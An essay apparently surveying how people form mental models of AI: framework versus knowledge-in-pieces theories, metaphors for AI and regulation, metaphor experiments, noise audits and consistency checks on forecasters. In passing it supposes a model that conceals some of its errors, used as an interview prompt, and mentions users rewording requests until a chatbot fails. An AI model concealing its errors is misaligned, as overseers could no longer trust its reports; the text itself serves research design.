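Another problem used a yo-yo lying on its edge, which rolls towards a gentle pull on its string. Every child expected a block to move in the direction of a push, but all six high-school students expected the yo-yo to roll away from the pull. Only three of the eight elementary pupils made this mistake. diSessa and colleagues suggest that older students have learned from experience that pulling on round things makes them spin, and apply this instead of their usual rule about pushes.

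Someone who favours framework theories could reply that a framework sets broad limits and leaves such details open. diSessa and colleagues consider this reply weak, because nobody has shown which parts of a child's thinking are mere details, and students must change their ideas about these matters too to learn physics. Eight students are too few to show how varied such a group usually is, but the results do show that people who agree on one set of questions may disagree on another. Similarly, two people who both call AI "a tool" when asked about a chatbot may disagree completely about a research agent.

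### Later studies in other countries

Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, describe a series of studies in which students in several countries answered the same ten question sets and researchers coded the answers by both schemes. The results for 32 Turkish students fell between those of the two original studies, but closer to the American results. For a further study, researchers interviewed 201 students in Mexico, China, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States. Both studies suggested that the difference between the coding schemes could not explain the original gap. But the two schemes use the same seven meanings, so comparing them doesn't test the decision to count combinations.

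Clark and colleagues then compared the Turkish students from both studies, 78 in all from two cities. About 10% matched one meaning on all ten sets, and about 55% on at least eight. Students in the two cities did not differ significantly in how consistent they were or in which meanings they used, whereas the meanings American students used had differed between schools. Because Turkey has a standardised national curriculum and the United States does not, Clark and colleagues infer that schooling probably accounts for much of the variation. They suspect that language and culture account for variation among the youngest children, whom schools have had little time to influence.

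The inference from the two cities is not strong. Clark and colleagues justified their sample size for comparing average scores by assuming an effect size of 0.40, which they call medium but which is large by the usual convention. The study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation.

Age and field of study made more difference. Under the Greek coding scheme, 27% of the preschoolers and 74% of the high-school students matched one meaning on at least eight sets. Among 23 high-school students in one city, the American scheme counted seven of the eight specialising in science and mathematics as consistent, but only one of the seven in social sciences. The Greek scheme counted four of the seven social science students as consistent. So the choice of scheme can matter a good deal for a small group even when it hardly changes the overall figure. The broad "gravity and other"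 category may have made the older students and the science students look more consistent than they were.

These results fit neither theory in its simplest form, and both have changed. By 2013 Vosniadou and Irini Skopeliti described a framework theory as "a very skeletal structure" that lets people adjust to different situations. Such a structure is much closer to diSessa's view than a single theory that determines every answer would be.

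### How widely an idea applies and how it connects to others

diSessa and colleagues argue that asking whether ideas are coherent or fragmented runs two questions together. *Contextuality* concerns the range of situations in which a person uses an idea. *Relational structure* concerns how the person's ideas depend on one another. Suppose one person has forty ideas about motion that follow from each other like theorems in geometry, while another has four that are linked only by a loose resemblance. The person with four has fewer pieces but weaker connections, and it is unclear whose ideas are more coherent.

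The force interviews provide evidence about contextuality but, as diSessa and colleagues admit, almost none about relational structure. The interviewers asked whether there was a force and which force was larger, but did not test whether changing a child's mind about one case also changed the child's other answers.

Someone might likewise describe AI in a shop, a hiring office and a power station as "an unreliable assistant". This would show that the idea applies widely, but the person might still not connect the three cases.

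Barbara Tversky, a psychologist who studies spatial thinking, has proposed something similar about knowledge of places. She thinks people can have a coherent model of a simple or very familiar place, but argues that they often have a *cognitive collage* of partial information from different sources that may not fit together. For example, someone may know the way from home to the station and from home to the hospital but be unable to point from the station to the hospital. This matters only when they have to make that journey. Similarly, separate analogies for AI might each be adequate in their own setting but not much help in deciding which of two systems needs more supervision.

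The better account for AI may depend on the setting. diSessa and colleagues developed the knowledge-in-pieces account for subjects in which people have rich everyday experience, and they doubt that it applies equally to the shape of the earth, which children mostly learn about from other people. Many people now use chatbots every day, but hardly anyone has watched an AI system control a power grid. People might therefore have many small expectations about chatbots and a simple second-hand picture of the grid controller.

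### What a study of AI would have to ask

A comparable study of AI would have to ask the same person about several settings. Suppose half the people in one town picture every AI system as an employee and the other half as a machine. In a second town, everyone pictures some systems as employees and others as machines, but the two pictures are equally common in each setting. A survey that asked each person about only one setting would find an even split in both towns, although only people in the first town apply the same picture to every system.

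Clark and colleagues recommend asking students what will happen to a stone, instead of whether there is a "force" on it, because the word itself means different things to different people. "Risk" has the same problem, since some people will think of how likely an accident is and others of how bad it would be. An interviewer could present the shop chatbot, the hiring screen, the grid controller and the research agent in random order and ask about each:

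- What will the system do when it meets a case unlike any it has seen before?
- Who would notice a mistake, how soon, and could they undo it?
- What is the system most like, and in what way?
- Which of the other systems would fail in the same way, and why?

The interviewer should repeat a few questions later to measure how often people change their answers for no apparent reason. Some pairs of cases should differ only in appearance, like the string and the tube. For instance, the same model might control the same equipment through a friendly chat window or a panel of dials. Before the interviews, researchers should also decide which combinations of ideas will count as one model and how many mismatches to allow.

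Scoring the answers would be harder than in physics, where researchers can use Newtonian mechanics to show that the string and the tube are the same kind of case. There is no equally settled theory of which AI settings belong together. People may also have good reasons to judge some settings differently, so the study would have to check whether they apply those reasons consistently across settings.

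To test relational structure, the interviewer would have to tell people something new about the model, for example that it conceals some of its errors, and then repeat the questions about all four settings. A comparison group should hear something irrelevant, such as where the developer has its offices, because people may also revise their answers because the interviewer has asked again.

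## The comparisons used for AI and their effect on policy views

People rarely have to find their own comparison for AI, because politicians, journalists and companies offer plenty. Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, collected 55 of them in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them by what they describe:

- what AI is, such as a brain, a black box or an alien
- how it works, such as "autocomplete on steroids"
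- how people relate to it, such as a tool, an animal or a slave
- what people can use it for, such as a weapon, a judge or "the new electricity"
- its side effects, such as polluting the information people find online

Each comparison draws policymakers' attention to some problems and away from others. If they think of AI as a product, they will probably use product safety law. Maas warns that this law may not cover risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell, or harms to fundamental rights that don't look like consumer harms.

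Maas argues that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems too lenient, because people draw conclusions from metaphors, and those can be false. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a product may expect a model to behave the same a month after it was sold, although its developer may have updated it by then. Maas does accept that an analogy can mislead by suggesting characteristics that AI doesn't have.

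### Four comparisons with existing technologies

Maas's list includes nuclear weapons and electricity but not medicines or aircraft. People tend to mention medicines and aircraft when they discuss what kind of regulator AI needs, rather than what AI is. Modelling an AI regulator on an existing one still implies a comparison. As Maas notes about international bodies, someone who wants an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, is tacitly comparing AI to nuclear technology.

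| Comparison | Who causes harm | How harm spreads | What inspectors can examine | Regulator that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States, terrorists or a careless plant operator | More countries acquire weapons, or radiation escapes from a site | Uranium, plutonium, reactors and enrichment plants | International inspectors and national licensing bodies |
| Medicines | A manufacturer, or a doctor who prescribes badly | Patient by patient | The compound, the factory and the trial results | An agency that approves each drug for stated uses |
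| Aviation | A manufacturer, an airline or a crew | One aircraft at a time, unless a whole fleet shares a flaw | Designs, maintenance records, flight recorders and wreckage | A certifying authority and separate accident investigators |
| Ordinary general-purpose technology | The people and organisations that use it | Gradually, as more of them adopt it | Particular products and workplaces | The existing regulator of each industry |

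The nuclear comparison makes people think about rivalry between states and the spread of dangerous technology. Inspectors can help control nuclear weapons because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and possible to count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the specialised chips that developers use to train large models, which inspectors could also count. The comparison no longer holds once a model is trained, because a thief can copy its weights and make further copies at almost no cost, which nobody can do with plutonium. Nuclear weapons also have almost no everyday use, whereas the same AI model may help an attacker and answer a shop's customers.

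"Nuclear" can also mean power stations, which suggest a different policy. Governments try to stop most countries from having nuclear weapons, but they license companies to run reactors.

Comparing AI to medicines suggests that a developer should have to prove a system is safe and useful before selling it. The comparison suits the hiring screen fairly well, since a regulator could require tests on past applications and approve the screen for that use only. Testing a general-purpose model is harder. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation works for 3,000 test questions put to a chatbot, but only if they resemble the questions users will ask. Even then, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could fail on nearly 1,000 of them. Some users will also try to make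 it fail by rewording a request until something works, so their questions are not a random sample.

Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design and also license the airline and the pilots. This approach would suit the grid controller, where the developer, the power company and the operators can each make mistakes. Aviation also has experience with flaws that many machines share. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down. Authorities then grounded the fleet around the world. They could not do this with a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. Investigators also know when an aircraft has crashed, but they may not know when a hiring screen has wrongly rejected good applicants, who may never find out why they were rejected.

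Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend the fourth comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that inventing a technology is much faster than putting it to use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI follows the same path, society will have time to adapt, and most safeguards should be placed where AI is used. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can scan messages for signs of fraud.

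This is a good argument about hospitals and power companies, which change slowly, but a much weaker one about harms that don't need wide adoption. A criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it gets access, and a developer can use a model inside its own systems immediately, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too. That is plausible for finding flaws in software, but less plausible when the defence requires millions of people to change their habits.

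### Opposite advice on licensing

Someone who compares AI to medicines will probably want developers to need a licence before they release a general-purpose model, since nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences to build or distribute powerful AI. They think licences would be hard to enforce and would leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, so that a single failure could do more damage.

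It helps to write down what the two sides disagree about. Let *q* be the chance that a new model has a serious fault, *d* the chance that a review before release would find it, *H* the harm the fault would do before anyone could correct it, and *C* the cost of the licensing system for each model, including delay and lost competition. If a review prevents the harm whenever it finds the fault, a licence is worth having when

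*q* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *q* is 10%, *H* is £1 billion and *C* is £20 million. If a review finds half of all serious faults (*d* = 50%), it prevents £50 million of expected harm and is worth the cost. If it finds one in ten, it prevents only £10 million and isn't worth the cost. The comparison with medicines encourages people to assume that *d* is high, because drug trials find many problems. The comparison with electricity encourages them to assume it is low, because the harm depends on what customers do later. Neither comparison is evidence of how many faults a review of an AI model would find.

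The formula also shows how one person could coherently give both answers. *H* is larger for downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, than for a model that the developer can withdraw from its own servers within minutes. Someone might therefore want a licence for the first kind of release but not the second. The nuclear comparison supports licences for a different reason, to limit who has the technology. A government with that aim would care about protection against theft, which a drug-style review of the model's behaviour would barely assess.

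### What the public compares AI to

The public mostly uses other comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About 1,000 people took part in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and the samples closely matched the national population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Each participant answered "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing "AI is like …" and giving a reason. After removing answers that participants had probably generated with ChatGPT, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. A program grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main ones.

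Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10% of the metaphors, as did brains. Search engines made up 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each. Only 57 people (0.5%) compared AI to a thief. None of the 20 groups concerns nuclear technology, medicines or aviation. This is unsurprising, because people were asked how AI works rather than how governments should control it, and a chatbot resembles a search engine much more than a nuclear reactor.

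Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. The human-likeness score for "AI is a teacher", for instance, compares a model's probability for "he" or "she" in place of "AI" with its probability for "it". Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The scores for warmth and competence are rough. The researchers' own examples include "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" scored as warm.

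People whose metaphors suggested warmth and competence tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it. Trust was higher among people who called AI a brain or a god, and lower among those who called it a thief. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained a further 6%. These percentages were slightly lower for willingness to use AI.

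Cheng and colleagues rule out concluding from their survey that the metaphors caused the trust, because they asked different people each month and asked each person only once. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a review of this research, nevertheless treats the result as evidence that trust can be "metaphorically manipulated". Some of the link between metaphor and trust is almost guaranteed, because a person who writes that AI is "like a wise old friend" who gives "very helpful advice" has already said that they trust it. The survey also measured trust and willingness to use AI, not views on regulation. Each person gave one metaphor for AI in general, so the survey cannot show whether they would have chosen a different one for AI used in a power grid.

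### Experiments on crime

Testing whether a metaphor changes people's views requires deciding at random who reads it. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half of the students, chosen at random, read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" it. The crime figures were identical. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the text, while most named the crime figures.

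Four online experiments explored how this happens. In the first, a single word ("beast" or "virus") produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%. In the second, people gave a synonym for one of the words and then read about Addison without any metaphor. The gap disappeared, so just thinking of a beast does not explain the effect. In the third, people chose one of four issues to investigate, and 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. In the last, the metaphor came at the end of the text and made no difference to this choice. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising what people read after it.

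*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported similar results when people chose the best policies from a list. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no effect of the metaphors in four follow-up experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and in two of the experiments also asked about people's preferences before they read the text. They suspected that the original text did not test one word alone, because later phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" suit both a beast and a virus, so they also wrote versions without those phrases. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

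The first three of these experiments had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for a reasonable chance of detecting a small effect, and made the fourth experiment large enough. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) reports two new experiments in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky again found that metaphor had an influence. They also found that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime, and argued that researchers need to know current opinion before they can measure a metaphor's effect on it.

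Metaphors probably affect views on crime in some conditions, but by less than the first experiment suggests. The studies that found an effect all come from the same two researchers, while an independent team found no effect with larger controls. Even in the original experiment, a majority favoured enforcement after reading either metaphor.

### An experiment on AI

Metaphors could influence people's views on AI more than their views on crime, because people know less about AI and have weaker opinions about it. The most relevant experiment so far gives little support for this. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 Americans recruited between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some articles were about large language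 models and others were about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works and who is responsible when AI does harm. They used Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect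 on one, whether AI will match human teachers. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

Another group read articles that warned of catastrophe. They came to view AI's effect on society much less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change, and had less confidence in safety testing, with a factor of about 37. Their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm did not appear to change. The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks, because this part of the analysis had no comparison group and the questions on that topic were different before and after the reading, which could explain part of the drop. But the change in people's overall view of AI is hard to explain in this way, and it suggests that arguments and claims about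 AI matter more than whether a text says that models "think".

The experiment measured the effect of only one reading session, whereas people may hear the same metaphors for years. It also tested human-like wording, which is a narrower matter than comparing AI to a medicine or to electricity. One of the articles about catastrophe included the claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, but it also made many other alarming claims, so the effect of that comparison can't be isolated. Researchers could test the effect of comparisons directly by giving all participants the same facts about a model, comparing it to a medicine for some, to electricity for others and to nothing for the rest, and then asking whether developers should need a licence to release it.

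### Metaphors that people choose to express a view

Outside experiments, people usually choose their own metaphors, often to defend a view they already hold. Maas describes lawsuits in which artists accused the makers of image generators of infringing copyright. The artists' side called the generators "collage tools", which copy and paste pieces of existing work. Critics of this description instead compared a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Presumably neither side needed its metaphor to decide who should win.

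The choice of comparison may also affect who is liable for what chatbots say. American law protects websites from liability for content that their users post. If courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its developer may share some of this protection, but if they treat it as the author of its answers, the developer may be liable for false statements. This gives developers a financial reason to prefer the search engine comparison, so we can infer little from their choice of metaphor about how their staff think the model works, although the metaphor might persuade a judge.

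It is often unclear whether a comparison shapes policy views or policy views shape the choice of comparison. For years, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea, air and space. Maas presents this as a metaphor with large consequences, including support for creating a new military command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, which summarises his work, calls the metaphor "strategic rhetoric" that helped justify what the military was doing. Both accounts could be right if officials who already wanted the command used the metaphor to persuade others.

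In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) argues that advocates choose metaphors strategically, such as the "race" to develop AI, which emphasises speed at the expense of safety. He also criticises researchers who use loosely defined methods to identify metaphors in political texts and then cite psychological experiments to support claims about the metaphors' effects. He proposes a standard list of 49 types of metaphor, which should make studies easier to compare. But counting how often politicians mention a race cannot show whether the word made anyone want faster development, because people who already want it are likely to use the word.

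Slight evidence suggests that people's views of AI can also change the metaphors they use. Hou and colleagues asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, both before and after the reading. Those who had read about catastrophe used more human-like language the second time, but there was little sign that people copied human-like wording from the other articles. The researchers call the evidence for the first result strong, but the reported Bayes factor is only 2.671, and elsewhere they describe a slightly larger one as weak.

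Researchers could follow the same people over time, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, to test whether metaphors shape people's attitudes to AI or attitudes shape their choice of metaphor. If people call AI a thief before they come to distrust it, the metaphor may have influenced them. If the distrust comes first, they probably chose the metaphor because it fitted what they already thought.

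## How inconsistency in risk judgements is measured

The usual way to measure inconsistency between assessors is a *noise audit*, in which several people judge the same cases independently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the method in *Noise* (2021), using "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. At an insurance company, they had underwriters set premiums for the same five invented customers. The median gap between two underwriters was 55% of the average of their two premiums, about five times what most underwriters and executives had expected.

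An auditor can measure inconsistency without knowing the right answer, which is a large advantage in judging AI risk. Nobody knows the true risk from an AI grid controller, but if one assessor rates it 9 out of 10 and another rates it 5, at least one of them is wrong.

### Level noise and pattern noise

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer doctors, give the book's formula for splitting noise into two parts:

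total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some assessors are stricter on average than others, and pattern noise because assessors disagree about which cases are riskier. Each is a standard deviation, so its square is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose three assessors rate the shop chatbot, the hiring screen, the grid controller and the research agent from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk).

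| | A | B | C | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Hiring screen | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Grid controller | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2.67 |
| Research agent | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Average | 4.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 2.17 |

The ratings of the research agent are 3, 1 and 2 points from their average of 5, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 4.67. The total noise is the average of the four variances, 2.17. The auditor calculates level noise from only the bottom row, which shows each assessor's average. These averages are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 points from the overall average of 5.25, so their variance is 0.125. The remaining 2.04 is pattern noise.

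The three assessors are therefore about equally strict but disagree about which settings are dangerous. A thinks the research agent is as safe as the chatbot, while C thinks it is more dangerous than the grid controller. If A became stricter by adding 0.75 to every rating, all three averages would match, but total noise would fall only from 2.17 to 2.04. Even the small amount of level noise may be due to chance, because people who disagree this much about individual cases will rarely have identical averages over only four of them.

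Some of the pattern noise may be *occasion noise*, variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The table can't show whether A has a settled view that research agents are safe or was distracted when rating this one. To find out, the auditor would have to ask everyone to rate the systems again a few weeks later. If each person's two ratings of a system always differed by one point, the occasion variance would be 0.5 (half the squared difference), and about 1.54 would remain as stable disagreement. The auditor should also add other systems to the list, so that people can't just remember their first answers.

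A noise audit compares different people's ratings of one system, so it can't show whether the differences within one person's column are warranted. A rates the grid controller 9 and the research agent 2. A may have a good reason, such as tight limits on what the agent can reach, or may never have thought about how a research agent could do damage, so the auditor has to ask. The assessors also need the same information, since C might rate the agent higher only because C knows that the agent can change the company's servers. If all three had rated the grid controller 2, the audit would have found no noise in that row, however dangerous the controller was.

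Audits of real risk estimates have found large disagreements. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the risks that several diseases posed to the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam, after its release into the wild. The average difference between two experts' best guesses ranged from 106% to 132% across the four quantities they estimated. If the percentages mean the same as in the insurance audit, a difference of 120% means one estimate was four times the other. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds, under a procedure that includes discussion. Between the rounds, noise increased for nine of the 20 estimates, decreased for seven and stayed the same for four.

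Different audits may also use "pattern noise" to mean different things. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) studied the labels that people give to test questions for AI, such as whether "He drinks milk" is a plausible sentence. They first defined pattern noise as the variation between the average labels of different sentences. On this definition, people who agree perfectly that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not still have pattern noise of 0.49. They noticed this problem and proposed another formula, which measures how much disagreement varies from sentence to sentence. But this formula would give zero if people split evenly on every sentence.

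### Psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot answers

Researchers measured noise long before the book gave it that name. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* divides it into poor inter-rater reliability (different people disagree) and poor intra-rater reliability (one person's decisions change over time). A common measure of inter-rater reliability is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

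ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + noise variance)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that ratings differ only because the cases differ. An ICC near 0 means that a rating depends almost entirely on who gave it and on chance. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether experts agree about the safety of chatbot answers on mental health. Four language models each answered 90 invented user messages, some about suicide, psychosis or addiction. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session and then separately rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm.

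The ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. It was 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. The invented ratings in the table above have an ICC of about 0.32, so these psychiatrists agreed less than assessors A, B and C. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC for severity to 0.406. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where the average distance from the mean rating was about 0.60 points, than on answers about ADHD, where it was 0.46.

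The ICC is lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly an answer states the limits of what a chatbot can do. Jafari and colleagues also report *Krippendorff's alpha* for this factor:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers estimate the disagreement expected by chance by comparing ratings drawn at random from the whole collection, whichever answers they belong to. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, so the psychiatrists' ratings of the same answer differed more than randomly paired ratings would.

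Alpha can be negative because the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders, but also because one was consistently stricter than another. If one person gives every answer in a large set a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they never disagree about which answer is better, but alpha is close to −1. This is because two ratings of the same answer always differ, while two ratings drawn at random match about half the time. Similarly, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while psychiatrist A's ratings were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues stress that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, but this adds little, since C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

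Interviews explained the gap. C gave a high score only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different but coherent clinical philosophies, so an average of their ratings may represent nobody's view. This is convincing for boundaries, because fatigue or carelessness is unlikely to produce the same score 332 times, but it is less certain for the other factors. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't separate stable disagreement from occasion noise.

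C's overall outlook is also in some doubt. The paper defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high scores for severity and likelihood as meaning more harm. C gave the highest scores on both. If high scores mean more harm, C was the strictest throughout. If 5 was the best score, C was strict about empathy and boundaries but the most relaxed about harm.

Neither statistic can show whose standard was right. Splitting the question about boundaries in two would help. The psychiatrists would probably agree almost every time on the factual question of whether an answer states that it comes from an AI. The developer could decide openly, as a matter of policy, whether answers should state this, instead of averaging 2s and 4s.

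Another weakness of the ICC is that it depends on how much the cases differ, which matters when comparing studies. Suppose the noise variance is 2 in two studies, but the variance between cases is 2 in one and 8 in the other. The ICC is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second, although the assessors are equally noisy. A company could raise its ICC just by adding some obviously harmless systems and some obviously dangerous ones to the test.

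### Two assessors' scores for security controls

Researchers often use *Cohen's kappa* when two assessors choose from a short list of scores. It compares how often the assessors agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. *Weighted kappa* also accounts for how far apart the scores are.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. Huang, Halak and Kang scored security controls in AI software from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), using only certain files from each project as evidence. A second assessor then independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects, KServe and vLLM, both used to run AI models. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases and were one point apart in 11 of the other 12.

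These 30 pairs of scores give three different kappas, depending on how heavily each disagreement counts.

| Penalty for a disagreement | Average penalty | Average expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the gap | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| The gap | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| The gap squared | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.73 |

In each row, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Squaring the gap gives the highest kappa because chance would produce many gaps of two or three points, while the assessors had only one gap of two points and none of three. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore state the weights and choose them according to how much damage each kind of error does.

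A single point could sometimes make a large difference under Huang and colleagues' framework, although they argue that one-point differences are unlikely to have much effect on the final results. If a core defence against an attack is missing, the framework gives that attack the highest feasibility score, however good the other defences are. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored a control as missing and the other did not.

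The two assessors were about equally strict, with average scores of 0.93 and 1.03. As in the invented example, they differed mostly over particular cases. For vulnerability scanning, one gave KServe 0 and vLLM 2, while the other gave KServe 2 and vLLM 1, so they would disagree about which project needed attention. Huang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to security practices that a project describes in its documents but has no file to prove it follows.

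The assessors settled disagreements by re-examining the evidence together and keeping the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. This produces a single score and is suitably cautious, but it doesn't show that the lower score is correct. A high kappa would not have shown that either, because two assessors who trust the same misleading document will agree.

### Checking one assessor's judgements

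Researchers can also look for contradictions between a single assessor's judgements. In the simplest method, an assessor rates a system under one description and, some time later, under a reworded but equivalent one. The researcher counts how often the ratings differ, and how often they differ when the wording stays the same. If 30% of ratings change after rewording and 20% change without it, rewording accounts for only about 10 percentage points.

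Giving the two versions to different groups is easier, but comparing the groups' averages can hide inconsistency. If the second wording makes half the people more worried and the other half less worried, the average may not change. Reworded pairs also can't show that an assessor was wrong to react to the wording. Someone who hears about a system's failures instead of its successes may reasonably suspect that the speaker knows of a problem.

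Researchers can count how often people's probability judgements break the rules of probability theory, or measure by how much. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, warn against concluding that people who break these rules don't understand them. They argue that people reason according to probability theory but with random errors, and that these errors can produce systematic biases.

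Random memory errors could make estimates of AI risk inconsistent. Suppose that someone estimates an event's probability by recalling past cases, and misremembers whether the event happened in 5% of them. An event with a true frequency of 1% will seem to have happened in 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.9% of cases. If this person is asked separately about six routes to disaster that can't happen together, each with a probability of 1%, the estimates add up to about 35%. If asked about a disaster by any of the six routes, the same person says about 10%. These answers contradict each other even though the person follows the rules of probability apart from the memory errors.

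In some combinations of judgements these errors cancel out. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If misremembering pushes all four estimates towards the middle in the same way, the errors cancel, because two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted. Costello and Watts found in data from two experiments that people's judgements came very close to probability theory for combinations in which the noise cancels. A researcher who wants to know why an assessor's estimates are incoherent should therefore test such combinations as well as count the rules the estimates break.

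Researchers now apply similar tests to AI systems that make forecasts or other judgements. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in cases where the answers are hard to check. They found, for example, that GPT-4's forecasts implied a sporting record would get worse over time. An AI model that made bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record.

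Paleka and his co-authors later developed a measure of how bad a contradiction is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), they treat a forecaster's probabilities as prices at which other people can bet. If the probabilities contradict each other, a clever bettor can make a profit whatever happens, and the size of the largest guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. Suppose the forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and, when asked separately, probability *q* to the event not happening. Under the betting rules they use, with a stake of $1, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

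−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 100%, and a forecaster fails the check if it is 0.01 or more. Someone who answers 50% and 53% passes easily, with a profit of about 0.001. Someone narrowly fails if they give a 1% chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe and a 96% chance that it won't, although the total is again three points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, which seems right for catastrophic risks, because answers of 1% and 96% imply chances of catastrophe of 1% and 4%, and a fourfold difference could change a decision.

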